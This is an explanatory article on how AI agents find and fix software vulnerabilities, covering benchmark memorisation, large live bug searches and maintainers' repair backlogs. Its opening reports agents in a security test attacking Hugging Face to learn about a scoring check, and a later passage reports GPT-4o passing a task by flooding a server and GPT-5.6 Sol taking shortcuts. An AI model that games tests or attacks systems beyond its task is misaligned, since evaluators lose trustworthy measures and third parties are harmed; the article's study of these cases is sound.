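There is also some evidence from 2026 that models recognise when they are being tested. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test attacked an outside platform to learn about a scoring check that didn't exist. The agents evidently recognised that they were being scored, but that doesn't mean they remembered particular flaws from training.

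### Measuring how closely two fixes match

Memorisation is harder to detect, because AI companies rarely publish their training data. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of it in the finished patches. In one example, a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. The two patches differed in a comment and the wording of an error message, and Codex also changed the limit of a loop.

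A plain text comparison would make those two patches look quite different, so the team devised a score called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × shared code + 0.3 × shared code, with keywords counting more + 0.2 × shared structure + 0.2 × shared data flow

The first two parts compare short runs of words and symbols in the changed lines. They treat added and deleted lines separately, ignore comments, and replace numbers and text values with placeholders. The third part compares the branches and loops around the change, and the fourth compares how values pass between variables. Shen and colleagues classed a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

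The threshold was chosen using the model Kimi K2.6's repairs of 100 past flaws. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix. The threshold was then tested on another 100 patches. The researchers considered every patch that scored above 0.75 similar, but only 1.1% of those that scored below it. The score is therefore good at finding similar patches, but the test couldn't show whether a similar patch came from memory, because nobody knew which fixes Kimi had memorised.

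The team applied DiffBLEU to fixes for SEC-bench's 300 flaws. In one setting, the model worked alone and received the code that the developers had changed. In the other, it worked as an agent with the whole codebase, the PoC and the means to test its patch. The table gives the share of patches that scored above 0.75 on DiffBLEU. The last column gives the agents' results on PatchBench.

| Model and agent | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
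|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On average, the share rose from 11% for models alone to 25% for agents. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall more of what it has seen. But even without recall, an agent's fix should be closer to what a developer would write, because the agent can see how the surrounding code handles errors, test its patch and discard attempts that fail.

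Many fixes are also only a few lines long, so they can't vary much. If a program reads past the end of a block, two competent programmers may well add the same length check. DiffBLEU makes such coincidences more likely to count, because its first two parts treat checks that differ only in a number as identical.

A third possible explanation is that agents looked up fixes in SEC-bench's full history. Agents had access to the codebase and models working alone did not, so this could have produced the same gap. Shen and colleagues turned off web tools for PatchBench, but they don't mention removing the history for the SEC-bench runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts on most of Luo and colleagues' matched tasks, but it can't have copied most of its SEC-bench fixes closely, since only 22% passed the threshold.

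The low scores on PatchBench don't settle the question either. Shen and colleagues rewrote the code and the reference patches, so even a remembered fix would match less well. They also chose flaws whose cause is away from the crash, which agents often try to fix in the wrong place. About 40% of the agents' patches on PatchBench scored zero because they changed none of the code that the reference patch changed.

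Two further measurements would help: how often developers who have never seen the official fix write a patch that scores above 0.75, and how often agents do so on flaws disclosed after their training cutoff, with the history removed. Without them, 25% is best read as a rough upper limit on close copying from any source. A model could also reproduce the idea of a memorised fix in different code, which DiffBLEU would not detect.

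Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to training data, and say they aim to raise awareness of the risk. Le and colleagues argue that memory can't explain most successes, because an agent that recalled official fixes would also pass the developers' new tests, and many patches that stop the PoC fail them. This is a good argument against memory as the main explanation, but fixes could still be memorised in a quarter of cases, since Claude Opus 4.7 passed those tests 61% of the time.

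### What 97.3% and 97.2% have in common

With the same $5 limit and reasoning setting on both benchmarks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks. If its SEC-bench score had depended heavily on remembered fixes, it should have done worse on PatchBench, where the old fixes no longer fit the code. The similar results are good evidence that this agent doesn't need a memorised patch to stop a known crash.

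These results are weaker evidence about how much memory contributed to the SEC-bench score. The flaws and projects differ, and both scores are close to 100%, so a difference would be hard to detect. An agent can also stop most crashes by adding a check at the point of failure, without remembering the original fix or understanding the cause.

The comparison also doesn't show whether memory helps an agent write a correct fix, because Shen and colleagues didn't apply all of PatchBench's checks to SEC-bench. They could test this by giving agents the same flaws in original and rewritten forms and applying every check to both. Better results on the originals would suggest that memory helps, provided the rewriting hadn't made the code harder to understand.

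### Before and after the training cutoff

Shi and colleagues reasoned that an agent helped by memory should do better on flaws disclosed before its model's training cutoff. *CyberGym* had made the same comparison with older models and an easier task, in which the agent receives a description of the flaw. The table combines both sets of results. Shi and colleagues give no sample sizes, so the table's last three counts of recent flaws are estimates based on their percentages and test statistics.

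| Model | Benchmark | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Recent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% | 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% | 113 |
| o4-mini | CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 cap | CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% | about 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost cap | CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% | about 69 |
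| GPT-5.2, $10 cap | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% | about 46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the samples are small. GPT-5.2 probably succeeded on six of 46 recent flaws, and with so few flaws, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly nine points. The 95% interval for its advantage on older flaws runs from about −2 to 19 points. Detecting a nine-point advantage reliably would take roughly 160 recent flaws.

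Opus 4.5's success rates are almost equal, which looks more reassuring, but with the $10 cap the data are still compatible with a difference of about ten points, or half its success rate, in either direction. Shi and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence of an effect, but this is far from showing that there is none.

Their measure of success also makes memorisation hard to detect. They used stage 3 of CyberGym-E2E, which gives credit for finding and fixing any flaw. In about 60% of Opus 4.5's successes on the original tasks, its patch didn't stop the recorded crash. A model that had memorised the recorded flaw would have an advantage on that flaw, but the score also counts many others. Comparing stage 4 results, or success in the patch-only setting, would test for memorisation more directly.

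A flaw's age could also affect its difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory. Recent flaws may be harder because earlier fuzzing removed the easy ones, or easier because they are in new code that few people have checked. So even a significant drop in success rate after the cutoff wouldn't prove that a model had memorised older answers.

One small result suggests that agents can find flaws without having memorised them. Without a description of the flaws, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 CyberGym flaws disclosed after its training cutoff. That is 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark.

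Both findings can be right. Shen and colleagues looked at the text of a fix when the agent already had a crash report, while Shi and colleagues measured the whole job, in which most runs fail before the agent finds anything to fix. A model might remember how developers repaired a function but be unable to work out which input makes it crash.

### What it costs to keep answers out

The organisers of DARPA's contest avoided this problem by planting new flaws. Shen and colleagues consider that too expensive on a large scale, so they made PatchBench's tasks from old flaws.

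To make a task, they reverse the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back. They then look for the newest version of the project that the change can be applied to. That version must compile, the PoC must trigger the same sanitizer error in it, and the official fix must remove the error. If no newer version works, they discard the flaw.

Next, software rewrites the code that the fix would change. It renames variables, restructures loops, swaps blocks and operands, and inserts distracting code. A second tool makes one more random change to each piece, such as moving a condition into its own function. The researchers repair anything that breaks.

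Moving a flaw into a newer version of the code makes it hard to paste in the old fix, but an agent that remembers the idea can still apply it. The move also puts the official fix in the project's history, so deleting only the changes made after that version would no longer hide it. Once the tasks are public, future models can be trained on them, though researchers can repeat the process with other flaws.

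Benchmarks can instead use only flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff, but there may be very few of these. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the files that need fixing, has 500 tasks, of which 21 come from flaws disclosed in 2026. In a set that small, each task changes the score by almost five points. The set also goes out of date whenever a company releases a model with a later cutoff.

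Continually adding new flaws also takes work, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) found when they built *SEC-bench Pro* from flaws in browsers and the Linux kernel. Each flaw needs the right version of the source code, build settings and tools. They considered it infeasible to rebuild hundreds of these environments by hand, so they had coding agents do it, then checked that each proof of concept worked before the fix and failed after it. For V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, 450 security reports yielded 103 usable tasks.

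Live contests provide fresh tasks without this rebuilding. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) enter agents in live hacking competitions, after confirming that an agent with web search could cheat on an older set of puzzles. But next year's model will face different puzzles, so its score won't be directly comparable. Contest puzzles are also a poor substitute for large codebases.

A private test set can stay useful for longer than a public one. CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known flaws, that includes unpublished tasks. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if a flaw in a software component is exploitable in a product that uses it, uses expert answers that aren't online. Agents can search for background information without finding the answer, but someone has to pay the experts for every new task.

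Keeping a test private doesn't stop every shortcut. On CAISI's partly private test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it flooded the server with random data instead and passed. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Ding and Wu could count the faulty tasks in CyberGym because its descriptions, programs and fixes were public. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that developers publish the tasks but share the solutions only on request.

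## AI searches of software in use

An agent that finds a previously unknown flaw in current software can't have memorised the official fix, because nobody has written one yet. This is one reason Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, moved from benchmarks to live code when they tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its models' findings in open-source projects by 2 November. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but the model's first search of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found only one minor vulnerability.

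None of these numbers is a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained.

### How a search runs

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and ask Claude to find a security vulnerability, using a prompt of about a paragraph. For a large project, a model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Giving each agent its own file makes it less likely that hundreds of agents will report the same flaw.

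Each agent reads the code and runs the program, then submits either a bug report with a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing. Another agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and "interesting", which filters out bugs that would affect almost nobody. People check the most serious of the remaining reports.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a similar process that runs on Mozilla's existing fuzzing machines. Mozilla's engineers first watched the agents work and adjusted the instructions, then ran many agents in parallel. They also needed software to compare each finding with known bugs and track it until a fix was released. Mozilla says this surrounding system has to be built for each project, but that switching to a newer model is then easy.

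A search can also start from old flaws instead of files. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a system in which agents look for places where a project repeats a mistake that caused a past vulnerability. Two checks are meant to reject false alarms, others remove duplicates, and an engineer reviews the remaining findings.

Anthropic's running count shows where candidates drop out:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
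|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |

The largest drop comes before outside review. About 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer, though they had not necessarily been rejected. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the work, and it prioritizes findings that look serious. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed.

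The number of findings drops sharply again between confirmation and reporting. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything the firms confirm. Some confirmed findings are also of little use to a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true positives to include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of one another.

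### Results of the main searches

The table compares searches that have published results. The curl figures come from its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and from AISLE, a security company that searched the same code.

| Search | Findings before final review | Confirmed flaws | Severity | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, Mythos Preview, April | Not published | 271 | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | Mozilla |
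| curl, Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | Low | curl's maintainers |
| curl, AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | Low | curl's maintainers |
| curl, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | Low | curl's maintainers |
| FreeBSD, OpenAI, reported in June | Not published | 34 | 7 shown to give a local user extra privileges | OpenAI's researchers |
| Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reported in June | Hundreds | 32 with a working demonstration | 24 gave a local user extra privileges, 8 leaked kernel addresses | Automatic tests |

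The standard for a confirmed flaw varies. Mozilla decided which bugs needed a security fix, while OpenAI's Linux figure counts only issues for which the model produced a working demonstration. The remaining Linux issues could be false alarms or real flaws that the model failed to demonstrate.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's April report describes two searches in some detail. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, produced several dozen findings for under $20,000. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Most runs must have added nothing new, since there were far fewer findings than runs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, found a 16-year-old flaw and several others. Carlini and colleagues say they had no false positives in FFmpeg because AddressSanitizer checked every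 crash, and that the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to exploit.

In Anthropic's early evidence, human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. Results were less favourable in a larger sample from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so about 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated.

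Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the announcement doesn't give the rate. It also doesn't identify who assigned the severity ratings for the partners' flaws. If the model assigned them and reviewers lowered them as often as they did in open-source projects, the number of high or critical flaws would fall to about 6,000. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations.

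Outsiders could check very little of this at first. In June, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public record showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for asking readers to trust it without giving details.

By November, Anthropic's record had grown to 7,349 entries, each with a digital fingerprint of a bug report. When a report becomes public, anyone can compare it with its fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it. A match is good evidence that Anthropic had the report when it published the fingerprint, but the fingerprints can't show that a flaw is serious or that an unpublished report is correct.

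The models also find flaws other than memory errors. The public entries include one in the chat platform Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and become an administrator, and one in the publishing platform Ghost that let anyone read the database without logging in.

### Firefox

Firefox's developers have searched the browser with two generations of Claude. Anthropic sent them 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, all of them real. That work led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Two releases later, Mozilla fixed 271 such bugs found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla had also improved its search system by then, so the twelvefold rise is not due to the newer model alone.

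In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found the rest itself, made up of the 271 and another 111. It found about a third of the 111 with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with methods such as fuzzing.

Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that ordinary browsing could trigger and that produce a dangerous kind of memory error. It generally doesn't try to write an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, called a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to gain control of the computer. Some of the reported bugs let an attacker escape the sandbox. When searching for those, the agent could assume that the attacker already controlled the restricted process.

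Mozilla hasn't published how many findings it rejected, so nobody else can calculate a false-alarm rate. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable. Mozilla describes logs in which agents tried this approach many times and failed, which is useful evidence that the redesign worked.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. It also quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

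The April search didn't find every flaw in Firefox, though that may be possible eventually. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found another, which Mozilla fixed two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. OpenAI says the fix led five of the six Firefox entries to withdraw. If so, several human teams were probably relying on a flaw that was still in the browser after Firefox 150.

### curl

Stenberg accepted an offer to have Mythos Preview search curl's 178,000 lines of code. Someone else with access to the model ran the search and sent him the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl security team accepted only one. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with few false positives.

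Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", but he considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers. Three other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

Later searches showed that curl had more flaws left than the single confirmed one might suggest. By late May the project had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more and that OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, listed none. AISLE then searched the code, and within days curl's maintainers had accepted six of its reports as vulnerabilities.

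Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a win for his company's system. Stenberg's public post makes the comparison unusually convincing, since AISLE couldn't have chosen the baseline afterwards. But AISLE sells such searches, and its engineers had already spent a lot of time on curl. The result is therefore better evidence that code can still have flaws after a search finds none than that AISLE would outperform the others on an unfamiliar project.

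Three weeks after Stenberg's post, Anthropic itself reported a much worse flaw in curl, which one of its researchers had found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for searching open-source projects. In some circumstances, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. This was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, and the maintainers released the next version two weeks early to fix it. Stenberg reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that this version also fixed 21 other flaws. He thinks an attack using the high-severity flaw would be extremely difficult and would most likely just cause a crash.

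In November, the OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, rating one as medium severity and the rest as low. The maintainers accepted five, all as low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The suggested fix for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

Four of the 45 reports (9%) described no real problem and 40 (89%) described no vulnerability, so the false-alarm rate depends on whether a bug that isn't a vulnerability counts as a false alarm. Stenberg concludes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He notes that the project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity flaw.

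The 9% is fairly close to the 5.8% of findings that outside firms rejected in Anthropic's wider programme. Those firms could count a real bug as valid even if its maintainer didn't consider it a security problem. Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's 94.2% and curl's 11% may therefore come from different definitions of a valid finding.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Big Sleep

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that Codex Security scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases between March and June. People marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check classed more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings or say how many were vulnerabilities. The automatic count could include findings where developers changed the code for some other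 reason.

For an earlier month of testing, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* reports 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one for every hundred changes scanned. The tool had produced less than half as many false positives as its prototype, but the number remaining can't be calculated without the prototype's rate.

OpenAI's searches of individual programs are easier to interpret. Its researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction. They found more than ten in Safari in about a week of work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce "a high volume of false positives". When OpenAI works with open-source projects, engineers from Trail of Bits review every security finding before a maintainer sees it.

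In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reported that the security company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Another security company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model for this work.

Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team developed Big Sleep, an early agent for finding flaws in software in use. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in the database SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025 it announced the agent's first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. The agent found and reproduced each one without human help, and an expert checked the reports before Google sent them out.

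### How the target affects the yield

The number of flaws an agent finds depends heavily on who has already searched the code. In its first search of curl, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. For a rough comparison, Anthropic's public list includes 11 separate findings in FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely, and 12 in LibreOffice, a set of office programs. Each has a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The FreeRDP findings are all rated high or critical, and the LibreOffice findings are all rated medium.

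These figures don't measure how neglected FreeRDP or LibreOffice was, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of runs on each project and the programs differ in size and purpose. Even wolfSSL, a cryptography library known for its security, has 12 findings on the list, including one that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites.

curl's own history is better evidence, because the code stayed largely the same while successive tools searched it. Earlier AI tools had led to hundreds of bug fixes, at least a dozen of them for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found one vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Stenberg attributes the decline partly to the earlier tools having removed the easier bugs. He expects a project that has never used such tools to find a "huge number" of flaws, whether it uses Mythos or another modern model.

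Previous testing also matters less if it targeted different kinds of flaws. Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed Firefox extensively, but fuzzers rarely find ways out of the sandbox. The agents also found bugs 15 and 20 years old that depended on unusual combinations of browser features. Most of the curl flaws that AISLE reported in August were in narrow configurations. According to Stenberg, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. Even perfect fuzzing for memory errors would have missed most of the others.

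### What the counts can't give

Two measures are useful for judging a search:

- precision = confirmed flaws ÷ reported flaws
- recall = flaws found ÷ flaws present

A search of software in use can show what share of an agent's reports are correct if somebody checks them and publishes the results. Measuring what share of the flaws the agent found requires an independent estimate of how many the code contains. In most benchmarks, researchers know that at least one flaw is present, so they can measure how often an agent finds it.

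Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points. It produced 595 crashes in the two least serious of five categories, so more than nine runs in ten produced no crash. The agent must have missed a flaw in some of those runs, and there may have been nothing to find in others, but the results don't show which runs were which.

Two independent searches of the same version could give a rough estimate:

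total flaws ≈ (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

For example, if one search found 20 flaws, another found 30 and 10 were the same, the estimated total would be 60. The two searches together would have found 40, leaving about 20 undiscovered. The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. AI models probably tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Companies would also have to publish complete lists from searches of the same version, including low-severity findings. The overlap between Calif and Wiz in PHP involves too few flaws for a useful estimate.

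Unsuccessful searches are also missing from the record. A company has little reason to announce that its agent searched a program for a week and found nothing. Stenberg's August post is an exception, but it came from a maintainer rather than the company that built the model. If companies publish mainly their successes, the average yield will look higher than it is.

The published totals also count different things. Mozilla groups bugs it finds itself, so three CVE numbers cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, but Anthropic's list has two CVE numbers for a single finding in at least four cases. The same type of flaw can also get very different severity ratings. Mozilla normally rates a use-after-free as high severity if ordinary browsing can trigger it, while one of the six low-severity flaws AISLE found in curl was a use-after-free.

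A count of crashes is an even poorer measure of the danger to users. Besides the 595 milder crashes in the OSS-Fuzz search, Mythos Preview took full control of what the program did next on ten targets. Carlini and colleagues report that all ten targets were fully patched at the time.

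## From a reported flaw to a released fix

Most of the work of getting a fix to users begins after the agent has finished. OpenAI conceded when it announced its repair programme that "discovery alone does not protect users". By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had fixed 629 of them (about 12%).

### What happens to a report

Triage comes first. Someone has to remove duplicate reports, judge urgency, reproduce the flaw, and decide whether it counts as a security problem under the project's rules. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that a team member reads every report to PHP and tries to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. The team is small and includes both volunteers and paid developers.

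The finder normally reports the flaw privately and keeps the details secret under an agreement called an embargo. According to Anthropic, the convention is to publish the details 90 days after discovering the flaw or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private channel more than ever.

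The maintainers then write a fix or review someone else's. They have to make sure it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything, which agents' patches often fail to do. They also have to apply it to every version they still support; PHP's emergency release in October covered four. Other people then turn the new source code into packages that users can install.

Installing a fix can be slow because many organisations don't know exactly what software they run. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, operators were working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had arrived.

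### Anthropic's backlog

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to a mailing-list post (Openwall, 2026). By November it had reported about 3,500 more, and maintainers had fixed another 532. The number of reported but unfixed flaws therefore rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Recent reports account for only part of the backlog. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unfixed more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower because the May total may include duplicates that Anthropic later removed, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

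Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports (3,635) by November, though a reply doesn't mean they agreed with the report or planned to fix the flaw. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. It also said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched bugs, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones by then, so the typical wait was probably much longer.

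Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is faster largely because the companies own the code, so their developers don't have to go through private disclosure or wait for a volunteer maintainer. But it doesn't say how serious the flaws were or who checked the patches.

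An outside check of Anthropic's public record, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found other problems. It counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, while Anthropic's summary page gave 421 fixes. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry, so the withdrawals are weak evidence against its claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real, though Garrity cites them as a reason to doubt it. The severity ratings are a clearer problem, because among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

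Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so maintainers had to read reports that required no fix. This is likely to happen more often as findings wait longer for review, especially when several companies search the same projects.

Going by Garrity's figures, maintainers fixed about 24 of Anthropic's findings a week between May and late August, and about 21 a week from then until November. If Anthropic's own counts are right, sending more reports has not led to faster repairs.

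### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and Microsoft tried to do more of the work before contacting anyone. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot of MDASH, a Microsoft system built by Taesoo Kim's group, in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 private reports to six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one finding in 20 became a report.

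商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Microsoft and GitHub filtered the flaws found in six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed that the remaining flaws were real and worked out how to fix them, spending an average of about two days on each project.

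By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The other 44 reports could include some that maintainers had rejected and some they hadn't got to yet, so they accepted at least 56%. The pilot's maintainers may have been better able than most to respond, because all six projects had received support from a GitHub security fund.

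An ImageMagick maintainer told the people running the pilot that it normally took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, reading 99 ordinary reports would take 50 to 99 hours. The maintainer said that checked reports with suggested fixes were much quicker to handle, but the news report doesn't include a measurement of the time saved. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

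### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026. Its security engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws and also write many of the fixes. Each project that joins gets an engineer for a week. In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and publicly filed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues (problem reports). Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix.

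These numbers include some pull requests that added tests, new features or automatic security scanning, so they are not counts of repaired vulnerabilities. The public tally also leaves out many security findings that the engineers reported privately. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, responded fastest, writing and merging eight fixes within hours of a private report.

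Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives the later totals, from early November, for 72 codebases. The engineers had found 2,055 issues and written patches for 679. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches (about 70%), and 207 were still open. Two-thirds of the issues had no patch, so even paid specialists were finding problems faster than they were writing fixes.

| Programme | Count taken | Reported | Fixed or merged | Share |
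|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH pilot | 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Patch the Planet | Early November | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| Anthropic's open-source searches | 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The shares are less comparable than they look because the projects count patches differently. On its summary page, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only once the maintainers have released the fix. By that standard, the MDASH pilot's share falls from 56% to 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%. Patch the Planet counts merged patches even if they haven't been released, and some of its issues aren't vulnerabilities.

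For comparison, GitHub (2023) reported that maintainers fixed about 80% of the flaws in its advisory database, and 96% of those reported by its own security researchers. Maintainers had much longer to fix those flaws, and the database probably contains few reports that they rejected. The 96% rate still suggests that careful human reporting can lead to a fix almost every time, at least when there are far fewer reports.

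### Bad reports, then too many good ones

Maintainers were complaining about AI-written reports well before these programmes began. In heise's *To the point of burnout*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation fears that sorting through them will wear out the people who do it. Larson suggests treating such reports as malicious, even when the sender only wanted to save time.

Autonomous agents later increased the volume of reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders couldn't answer questions about the flaws they had reported, which left the maintainers to investigate by themselves.

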